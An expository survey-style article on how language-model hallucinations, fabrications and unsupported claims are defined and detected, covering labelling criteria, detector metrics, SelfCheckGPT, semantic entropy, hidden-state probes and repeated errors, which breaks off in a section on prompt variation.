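# Epistemic integrity in language models: measuring fabrication, support from evidence and the stability of claims

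## What counts as a hallucination, a fabrication or an unsupported claim?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, write fluent text whether or not the text is true. They misdate events, cite articles that nobody wrote and drop a correct answer when a user objects to it. Researchers have built many tests for such failures, and "epistemic integrity" is one of the broad names for the quality they test. The name has no agreed definition. It can refer to several properties, and each of them needs its own measurement:

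- Factual correctness: whether a claim is true of the world.
- Faithfulness: whether a given text, such as a source document or a reference answer, supports a claim.
- Evidence coherence: whether the evidence that a model offers exists, supports the claims it accompanies and fits the rest of the answer. This is a working term and not an established metric.
- Claim stability: how far a model keeps a claim across repeated samples, new phrasings, added context or challenges.
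- Calibration: how closely stated confidence agrees with the share of answers that are correct.
- Abstention: whether a model declines to answer, or admits that it does not know, when it would otherwise have to guess.

A claim can easily be stable, or faithful to its source, without being true. For example, a model may repeat a popular misconception in every conversation, or a summary may copy an error from its source article.

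### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Near zero, the software almost always draws the most probable token, while higher values make the others more likely. Another setting, top-p, limits the draw to the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to at least p. A random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, fixes the sequence of draws. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, generated their test answers at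 a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, with a base seed of 42. With another seed, the software may draw a different token early on, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. Always taking the most probable token would remove this randomness, but that token could still be incorrect.

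### Claims, hallucinations and fabrications

Many measurements begin by splitting an answer into claims, which are single statements that can each be true or false on their own. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" contains two. The split has to preserve hedges because "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. In their scheme, a hedged statement is judged only if it commits the model to something falsifiable, such as a probability of 70%.

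The meaning of "hallucination" has broadened over time. Liu and colleagues trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any part of a summary that the source document did not support. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave what they considered the most inclusive definition: content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Chatbots, however, often answer without a source document, and the word came to cover false claims about the world too. In its broadest use, a hallucination is a false or unsupported claim that a model presents as fact. A reported hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the criteria used to judge claims false or unsupported.

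A fabrication is a hallucination that invents a specific item, such as a name, a date, a quotation or a reference. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a system summarised a BBC article about the politician Zac Goldsmith and referred to a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, who does not exist. Many hallucinations invent no such item. For example, a summary that contains only genuine names and figures may still say that a company's revenue exceeded analysts' expectations when it fell short of them.

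Faithfulness to a source and factual correctness can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summarisation might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might not, because it is true.

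An older scheme classifies hallucinations by their relation to the source. Ji and colleagues define an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. In their example, an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article does not mention, that claim is an extrinsic hallucination, even though it may well be true.

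Maynez and colleagues measured how often extrinsic content is true. They had trained annotators read 500 BBC articles, each with summaries from four neural systems and one by a journalist. Over 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained a hallucination. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and more than 90% of the extrinsic ones were erroneous. The systems are long out of date, so these percentages should not be applied to current models. The study also distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations slightly differently from the later survey, by whether the summary misused information from the article or brought in information from elsewhere. But it established that some additions are true, and the journalists' summaries often contained true information that was missing from the article. A grader therefore has to decide how to treat true additions.

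### Two labelling criteria

Valjakka and colleagues write the two competing criteria as formulas. Let a be an answer and R the reference, which in question-answering tests is often a word or a short phrase. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for claim c; R ⊭ c means that it does not; R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts c. With 1 for a hallucination and 0 for none, the criteria are:

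unfaithful(a, R) = 1 if some claim c in a has R ⊭ c; otherwise 0.

factually wrong(a, R) = 1 if some claim c in a has R ⊨ ¬c, or is specific and untrue; otherwise 0.

"Specific" covers dates, names, numbers, places and other details that a person can look up. "Untrue" means that a human annotator judged the detail false after checking the reference and, if that did not settle the matter, outside sources such as Wikipedia. The formulas differ in how they treat details that the reference does not mention. A one-word reference, for example, contradicts very few details even though it supports almost none.

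Take the question "What is the capital of France?" with the reference answer "Paris".

| Answer | What it contains | Unfaithful | Factually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris." | Correct core | 0 | 0 |
| "Paris, founded in 1887." | Correct core and a false detail | 1 | 1 |
| "Lyon." | Wrong core | 1 | 1 |
| "Paris, on the Seine." | Correct core and a true detail absent from the reference | 1 | 0 |

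The answer with the founding date fails both criteria, even though its core is correct, because the date is specific, false and unsupported by the reference. "Lyon" contradicts the reference. The criteria give different results only for the answer about the Seine, which is entirely true but unfaithful, because the word "Paris" does not support a statement about a river. If the makers of a test want to measure factual correctness but label answers by faithfulness, they will penalise a model for being informative. Valjakka and colleagues found that automated graders often make this mistake.

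The right criterion depends on the purpose. In a summary of a patient's file, a true statement from another source is a fault, because the reader will assume it came from the file. In a general conversation, such a statement is usually welcome. Ji and colleagues note that researchers tolerate very little hallucination in summaries and more in open-ended dialogue, where keeping the user engaged also matters.

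The factual-correctness formula does not count an unsupported remark against an answer if the remark is too vague to check. It also does not penalize "I am not sure", which asserts nothing about France, so a model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. If the reference is wrong, a true answer contradicts it and receives a 1. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports incorrect reference answers in TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions built around common misconceptions.

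Both formulas depend on how they treat claims that the evidence leaves open. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, classify each claim as supported, contradicted or undetermined by the evidence. The faithfulness criterion counts an undetermined claim as a hallucination, but Liu and colleagues' general definition does not. Under their definition, evaluators specify a reference (a document, a database, the real world), the part of it that is available to the model, and a rule for conflicts between sources. An output counts as a hallucination only if at least one of its claims is false according to that reference. In one of their examples, a model answers a question about Freedonia, the invented country in a Marx Brothers film, and adds that two million people live there. They mark the population claim "unknown" rather than false. This is careful, but it misses invented details that nobody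 can check, and readers need the most help with those.

### Disputes over the words

Bang and colleagues want to separate hallucination from factual error because the two need different remedies. They say a model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with its input or its training data, whether or not the output is true. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks in December 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. "Tokyo" is wrong by then, since Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but it is consistent with the training data, so by this definition it is not a hallucination. A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, without learning anything new, whereas an out-of-date model needs new information.

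Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues build their test questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it, so in practice their criterion is close to a check against Wikipedia. They also redefine "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the training data, which gives that word two meanings as well. A true addition to a summary is extrinsic in the older sense but intrinsic under the newer definitions, which extend "intrinsic" to statements that the input does not support.

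Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that it must, because a reply that admits doubt warns the reader. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work. The survey is small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

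Some researchers prefer the term "confabulation" because it sounds less like a disorder of perception, but it has added to the confusion because papers define it in conflicting ways. Farquhar and colleagues use it only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learnt a misconception. A paper by Kim and colleagues, which shares an author with the first (Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford), uses the word for confident errors that persist across every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting tested.

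A repeated misconception is thus a confabulation for Kim and colleagues but not for Farquhar and colleagues. The sotorasib answers are confabulations for Farquhar and colleagues but not for Kim and colleagues, because the correct variant appears in some of the samples. Both groups would call it a confabulation if a model gave a new wrong answer every time and never the right one. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term as Farquhar and colleagues do and gives "fabrication" as a synonym, although a model can invent the same non-existent book each time. The terms "variable error" and "repeated error" are plainer and avoid this conflict. A variable error is a wrong answer that changes in meaning when one samples the same question again, and a repeated error is a wrong answer that keeps its meaning in every sample.

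### Error rates, AUROC and Cohen's kappa

A detector is a method that scores how likely an answer or claim is to be a hallucination. A grader is a program or model that labels answers right, wrong or unsupported, and an LLM judge is a grader that is a language model. Researchers test detectors and graders against human labels. In an invented case that illustrates the arithmetic, people label 100 answers for factual correctness and a detector scores each answer high, middle or low.

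| Detector score | Hallucinations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 8 |
| Middle | 3 | 16 |
| Low | 1 | 56 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

Suppose the detector flags only the high scores. The false-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it flags, 8 out of 80, or 10%. The false-negative rate is the share of hallucinations that it misses, 4 out of 20, or 20%. Correct answers are four times as common as hallucinations in this set, so even a 10% false-positive rate makes a third of the 24 flags false alarms. If the detector flags the middle scores too, the false-negative rate falls to 5% and the false-positive rate rises to 30%.

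AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting half. The table yields 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The hallucination scores higher in 1,320 of them and ties in 232, so the AUROC is (1,320 + 116) / 1,600, or about 0.90. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and an uninformative one has 0.5. AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks answers, so it doesn't show where to set the threshold or whether the scores make sense as probabilities.

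Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels after a correction for chance. With the threshold at high scores, the detector and the people agree on 16 hallucinations and 72 correct answers, or 88%. But some of that agreement would come about by luck. The people call 20% of the answers hallucinations and the detector flags 24%, so two unrelated labellers with those habits would agree on 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.76 = 65.6% of cases. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

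κ = (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) ≈ 0.65.

A detector that never flagged anything would agree with the people on 80% of these answers and have a kappa of zero. For comparison, Valjakka and colleagues' two human annotators agreed on 271 of 300 answers, which gave a kappa of 0.81. A grader that flags too much can have the same kappa as one that flags too little, so the two error rates are needed to distinguish them.

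All of these figures depend on the criterion the human labelers use. Suppose the eight correct answers with high scores are the only correct answers of the "Paris, on the Seine" sort. If the labelers judge faithfulness instead, those eight become hallucinations. With the same threshold, the false-positive rate drops from 10% to zero, the false-negative rate drops from 20% to 14%, the AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.97 and kappa rises from 0.65 to 0.90. Only the labels have changed, which is why Belikova and Rykov treat such a result as a property of the detector and the benchmark together.

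## How can asking the same question many times expose a fabrication?

A language model that has learnt a fact usually reproduces it in every sample. If it has not learnt the fact, it still produces an answer, but that answer may change from one sample to the next. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability, because Messi may appear many times in its training text. After "John Smith is a", many professions have similar probabilities, so repeated samples may name different ones. A reader can therefore detect that the model is guessing without knowing who John Smith is.

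Detectors built on this idea need no reference answer or database. They ask a model the same question repeatedly and measure how stable its claims are across the answers. They can therefore catch errors that vary from answer to answer, but not errors the model repeats, because those look as stable as true claims.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues had a model write a passage at temperature 0. They then ran the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1 and compared each sentence of the first passage with all 20 new ones. A sentence that agrees with the samples scores near 0, and one that looks hallucinated scores near 1.

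They tried five ways of making the comparison. In the most accurate, an LLM reads a sampled passage and replies yes or no to the question of whether it supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average over all the samples. If 14 of the 20 passages do not support the claim that a footballer was born in Leeds, for instance, that sentence scores 0.7. A cheaper variant replaces the LLM with a small classifier for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. With N samples, the score of a sentence r is then

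S(r) = (1/N) Σₙ P(sample n contradicts r).

The two variants treat omissions differently. The LLM variant counts a passage that never mentions the birthplace against the claim, because the passage does not support it. A true but obscure detail that might appear in only one passage out of 20 can therefore get a high score. The NLI formula drops the "neither" class and weighs only contradiction against entailment. The remaining variants measure the similarity of sentences, set multiple-choice questions on the passage, or find the word in each sentence that is rarest across the samples. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, extends the word count by pooling words with similar meanings.

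For the test, GPT-3 wrote Wikipedia-style passages about 238 subjects, most of them people, and annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences. About 73% contained errors. The researchers scored each detector by the area under its precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong and recall is the share of wrong sentences that get flagged. Random scoring would get 73 out of 100. The LLM variant got 93.4 and the NLI variant 92.5, while the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities got 87.5.

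A harder task was to find the completely false sentences in passages that GPT-3 had not entirely invented. Random guessing scored 29.7, the best token-probability measure 38.9 and the LLM variant 53.2. The LLM variant was clearly better, but close to half of its flags, averaged over all levels of recall, were false alarms.

Much of the benefit came from the first few samples. Manakul and colleagues averaged the sentence scores for each passage and correlated the results with human ratings. The correlation was 0.78 with 20 samples and 0.76 with four. It rose to 0.86 when they replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, so the samples were a reasonable but weaker substitute for evidence. The LLM variant needs many queries. An average passage had eight sentences, so checking each one against 20 samples takes 160 yes-or-no questions. The researchers suggested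 the NLI variant as the practical compromise.

### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT scores individual sentences, while semantic entropy scores the question by how much the model's answers differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues, whose 2024 study in *Nature* is the usual comparison for later detectors, compute it as follows.

1. Sample. They put the question to the model ten times at a temperature of 1, changing only the random seed.
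2. Group. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. After "What is the capital of France?", the answers "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" pass this test. The program compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and opens a new group if none matches.
3. Estimate the probability of each group. The standard version adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in a group and divides by the total for all groups. If those probabilities are unavailable, a "discrete" version uses the share of samples in each group.
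4. Compute the entropy. If pᵢ is the probability of group i, the semantic entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Step 3 needs an adjustment for length. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, which makes long answers very improbable whatever they mean. Farquhar and colleagues use the average log-probability per token instead, which they admit has little theoretical justification. The discrete version avoids the problem, performed about as well in their tests, and is easy to work out by hand. Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats.

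| Ten samples fall into groups of | Terms of the sum | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 | 0.80 |
| 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 | 1.28 |
| 1 each | 10 × 0.230 | 2.30 |

A detector flags the question if the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold. Entropy does not show which group of answers is correct. In the second row, the seven matching answers may be wrong and one of the other three right. A detector can also flag correct answers when a question has many of them. For example, a model asked to name a chemical element may name a different one each time, which gives a high entropy even though every answer is correct.

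The grouping step is needed because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Suppose a model gives the capital of France as "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "France's capital Paris" twice and "The capital is Paris" once. The entropy of the exact wordings is 1.28 nats, as if the four wordings were conflicting answers. The semantic entropy is 0 because they all mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case in which a model, asked what sector of construction covers refineries and power plants, gave the industrial sector in three different wordings. The word-level measure predicted a confabulation, but semantic entropy did not.

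### The 2024 evaluation

Farquhar and colleagues took 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google queries) and SVAMP (elementary mathematics problems). Six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families answered in single sentences, which made 30 combinations of model and dataset. Some of the questions come with source passages, but the researchers withheld these because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. For each question, they also sampled one extra answer at a temperature of 0.1 as the model's best attempt, and GPT-4 marked it against the reference answer. Each detector's task was to predict which of these answers were wrong.

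| Detector | What it measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of the samples over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Probability of "true" when the model reviews its answer alongside the samples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread over token sequences, ignoring meaning | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | Output of a classifier trained on the network's internal state | 0.687 |

The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and across sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. An AUROC of 0.79 is high enough to help decide which answers to check first, but too low to certify any single answer. The wrong answers included repeated errors, which the method is not designed to find, so the researchers regard their results as a lower bound on its ability to detect errors that vary each time the question is asked.

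Longer texts must first be split into individual claims. When a model rewrites a biography, one version may cover the person's family and the next their career, so comparing whole paragraphs would pick up changes of topic. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They extracted 150 claims and judged 45 of them false. For each claim, an LLM wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 gave three new short answers to each. For each question, they computed the entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, then averaged the results over the six questions.

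This procedure found false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also had a higher AUROC than an adapted P(True), although P(True) did slightly better for systems that rejected more than a fifth of the claims. The test was small, and the procedure takes 18 new answers per claim. Most of its errors came from questions that did not address the point of the claim.

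### The cost of extra samples

Ten samples take roughly ten times as much computation as one answer. Grouping them adds nine comparisons if all ten answers agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison checks entailment in both directions. Sampling still takes more computation than grouping. According to the figures in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026), predictive entropy, which needs repeated samples but no grouping, takes 92% to 98% as much computation as semantic entropy.

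Stopping early on easy questions reduces the number of samples needed. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, keep a running probability distribution over the possible values of the entropy and stop sampling once that distribution is narrow enough. They also use the probabilities of the answers already drawn. If the first answer is "Paris" and the model gave that exact wording a probability of 0.95, all other meanings together can have at most 0.05, so the entropy is probably low. Their method matched the AUROC of the original with 59% of the samples on average, or about six instead of ten.

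A small sample also tends to underestimate the entropy, because some of the model's possible answers never come up. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, adapt a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed from the number that it recorded only once. If f₁ of the meanings in n samples occur exactly once, the estimated coverage is C = 1 − f₁/n. The basic form of the corrected entropy is

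H = −Σ C pᵢ ln(C pᵢ) / [1 − (1 − C pᵢ)ⁿ].

Multiplying by C shrinks each group's probability to leave room for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with this reduced probability appears at least once in n samples. Dividing by it gives rare meanings more weight. For groups of 7, 2 and 1, C is 0.9 and the entropy rises from 0.80 to about 1.00.

The correction fails if all the answers differ, because C is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on how strongly the answers entail one another. They tested this combination on four datasets and five open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. In every case, its estimate from ten samples was closer on average to the entropy from 100 samples than the uncorrected estimate was. They also found that an estimate of the number of possible meanings, used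 alone, predicted wrong answers better than semantic entropy did. This number is also easier to explain to a user than an entropy in nats.

Other methods change the samples. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of this research, describes one that steers the model towards answers with different meanings. Another turns the groups into the options of a multiple-choice question and reads the probability the model gives each option. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) proposes rewording the question, so that the samples also reflect the model's sensitivity to phrasing.

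### Newer models and the grouping step

Semantic entropy can lose its advantage on newer models. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested it on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with seven datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 and was close to chance on four of the datasets, because the sampled answers agreed too often. Depending on the dataset, 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations had all their answers in a single group, which always has an entropy of 0.

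The grouping method probably produced part of this agreement. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped answers whose embeddings were more similar than a set threshold. They did not test for entailment. Two summaries of a financial text that differ in one figure may have almost identical embeddings. On summaries of financial texts, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 for GPT-5.4, while a variant that used the same similarities without sorting the answers into groups reached 0.75. On handwritten cheques, the two scores were 0.50 and 0.77, so in both tasks the samples must have differed in ways that the threshold hid.

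This doesn't explain the results on every dataset. On SQuAD, the ungrouped variant reached only 0.55. Pawar and colleagues used SQuAD as a reading test with a short document, whereas the 2024 study withheld the passages to provoke errors, so their results are not directly comparable.

Token probabilities helped detect some hallucinations that semantic entropy missed. Pawar and colleagues combined the uncertainty over individual tokens with the variation in confidence between samples, and obtained AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.81 on GPT-5.4. But depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of the questions with hallucinated answers that all fell into a single group still scored lower than the typical question without a hallucination. No method was consistently best, and the confidence intervals of the leading methods overlapped.

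The original method also depends on its grouping model. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to group sentences. For biographies they switched to DeBERTa, a much smaller entailment model, and loosened the rule so that one-way entailment was enough, provided that neither answer contradicted the other. Under the strict rule, compatible answers about the launch date of BSkyB's digital television service had been wrongly separated. Two samples gave 1 October 1998 and one gave only the year. The date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the date, so the program made two groups. The entropy of those three answers is 0.64, although they don't conflict.

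*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, keeps the two-way rule and the entropy formula but uses a different entailment model from some earlier implementations, so two results called "semantic entropy" can be based on different groupings of answers. Languages other than English add another choice. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) grouped answers with multilingual embeddings and set the similarity threshold at 0.75 after an evaluation by native speakers.

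Very small models present a further difficulty. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) drew five samples per question from four open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. A simple measure of agreement between the samples had an AUROC of 0.638. Semantic entropy, which should be higher for hallucinations, was higher for correct answers. Cherif pooled three subject areas whose hallucination rates differed by a factor of up to 37, so differences between the areas may explain part of this reversal.

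Some researchers now treat stability and confidence as separate signals. *Beyond Output Confidence* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses false answers to which a model assigns a high probability. Its metric, Answer-level Intrinsic Cognition, measures how stable an answer remains over several randomised passes through the network. Combining this metric with a standard measure of output uncertainty can flag an unstable answer even if its probability is high. On three question-answering benchmarks, the combined score beat strong detectors that used uncertainty alone, with larger gains on hallucinations that people had constructed to be difficult. The stability metric would presumably miss an error that stays the same in every pass.

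### Detectors that read internal states

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, to produce each token. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict errors or uncertainty from these numbers, usually without repeated sampling. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes as a way to keep the signal of semantic entropy with less computation. Developers sample repeatedly to train such a probe, but the finished probe needs only the hidden states.

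Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, place a probe on the network's intermediate layers, where they expect to find confidence signals that the final layer loses. The probe adds less than 0.1% to the computation and can run before the answer is complete, so a system can answer immediately when confidence is high and handle other queries differently. Probes may also help when a model is confident but wrong. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, found that misleading text in the prompt often led models to give wrong answers confidently, and that a probe guided by token-level uncertainty improved the detection of unreliable answers.

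But probes require access to the hidden states, which companies often keep private, and many need training on labelled examples, which semantic entropy does not. Probes may also fail on unfamiliar questions. The embedding regression in the 2024 study, a probe trained on labelled examples, performed worse when Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a different dataset from the one they had trained it on.

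Detectors can also use token probabilities, which some companies release even when they keep the hidden states private. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compute the entropy at each token of a single answer and combine the mean with the maximum, so that one very uncertain token can raise the score of an otherwise confident sentence. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, their method performed best among detectors that need only one pass and no hidden states.

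## Which false claims pass a consistency check?

A consistency check counts a claim as probably true when the model's sampled answers agree. This inference is sound only if the model seldom repeats its mistakes, but it may repeat a myth or an outdated figure from its training text as consistently as a fact.

Agreement among a model's samples is also weaker evidence that an answer is true when the questions are harder. In an invented example, a model's samples all agree on 90% of the questions it answers correctly and on 30% of those it answers wrongly. If it gets 800 of 1,000 easy questions right, the samples agree on 720 correct answers and 60 wrong ones, so 92% of the unanimous answers are true. If it gets only 300 of 1,000 hard questions right, they agree on 270 correct answers and 210 wrong ones, and the share drops to 56%.

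*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman with fever and joint pain, whose doctors test her for Lyme disease. Two versions of Llama 3 get it wrong. The base version changes its choice when the researchers shuffle the options. The version tuned to follow instructions chooses tetracycline every time, although tetracycline, unlike amoxicillin, has known risks in pregnancy. A user who repeated the question would become suspicious of the base version but more confident in the tuned one.

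### Repeated errors

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers into repeated and variable errors. It compares a model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable token, with 15 more answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong greedy answer is a repeated error if all 16 answers mean the same, and a variable error otherwise. An entailment model compares the meanings, using the same two-way rule as semantic entropy.

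An error counts as variable if even one sample differs from the others, including by giving only the year where the others give the full date. Some of the "variable" errors must therefore be almost as stable as the repeated ones.

Tan and colleagues counted both types of error in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Variable errors became much rarer as the models grew. Repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of all mistakes. A consistency check may therefore catch a smaller fraction of a large model's errors than of a small one's. The models date from 2024, but the pattern fits later results on GPT-5.4, whose sampled answers often agreed even when they were wrong.

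To compare detectors, the researchers built two test sets for each model, one with only repeated errors and one with only variable errors. The two sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of correct ones. The table gives the mean AUROC over four models and two datasets.

| Detector | Variable errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
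| P(True), the model's judgement of its own answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe on hidden states, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same probe combined with a second model's | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than chance at detecting repeated errors. By definition, these errors show almost no variation, while some correct answers vary a little, so the detector tends to rank the errors as safer. Token probabilities did little better. The probe kept more of its accuracy, which suggests the hidden states contain some information about the error that is missing from the answers.

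The last row adds a second model, which receives the question and the first model's answer. A separate probe classifies the second model's hidden states, and the final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This method relies on different models tending to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error.

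A larger second model helped more. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, a probe trained on the same dataset had an AUROC of 0.825 on repeated errors. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised this to 0.879, and Llama's probe alone reached 0.874. Most of the useful signal therefore came from Llama, which needs only the text of the answer. The method could therefore work on a commercial model whose hidden states are private, though it would still miss misconceptions that both models share.

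### How much of the gap comes from the definition?

Tan and colleagues selected errors that were repeated across samples, then tested a detector that measures agreement between samples, so some of its failure was inevitable. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much.

They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three question-answering datasets, using 200 to 1,050 questions for each combination of model and dataset. Two, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, write one token after another. The other two, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which start with a masked answer and fill it in over many steps. Each model answered every question three times, and a question counted as a hallucination if none of the three answers contained the correct one. The researchers called the error a "ghost" if at least two of the answers matched and "flickering"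 if all three differed.

A score based on disagreement between the answers had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 for flickering errors but only 0.34 to 0.55 for ghosts, with a gap of 0.35 to 0.46 between the two. Darshan and colleagues do not treat this as independent evidence, because the score was almost perfectly correlated with the statistic they had used to sort the errors. They kept the sorting but replaced the detector. The gap shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29 when they compared the words of the full responses, and to between 0.08 and 0.26 when they compared embeddings. The gap stayed positive in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

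These detectors used the same responses that the researchers had used to sort the errors. To avoid this overlap, the researchers drew 18 answers from LLaDA to each of 50 questions per dataset, then used half for sorting and half for scoring. The gap remained clear on TriviaQA, at about 0.3. It was smaller on HotpotQA, at 0.14 for words and 0.08 for embeddings, and almost disappeared on PopQA. Another detector looked only at how a diffusion model filled in a single answer. Its AUROC for ghosts was 0.60 to 0.79, lower than for flickering errors, but the difference was statistically significant in only four of six cases. The definition therefore explains much of the original gap, but probably not all of it.

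The frequency of ghosts depended heavily on the model and on the rule for matching answers. With a rule based on shared words, ghosts made up 59–77% of hallucinations in LLaDA, Qwen and Llama, and 16–30% in Dream. Under two-way entailment, these ranges fell to 20–56% and 7–20%, respectively. Three samples are also few, and about a fifth of LLaDA's hallucinations changed category when the researchers used 18.

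One model may repeat the same wrong answer to a question while another gives a different wrong answer each time. Asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. Both models failed on 347 questions. LLaDA repeated its error and Dream varied on 181 of these, while the reverse happened on only 17. Each model repeated its error on 67. Whether an error repeats therefore depends partly on the model, which helps explain why a second model is useful.

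### Changing the prompt

Repeated sampling leaves the prompt unchanged, so it can miss an error that depends on the wording or layout of the question. Ganesh and colleagues varied the prompt for 16 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, they shuffled the answer options, shuffled the worked examples that precede the question, or paraphrased the text with a program. They call it "prompt multiplicity" when different prompts lead to similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions.

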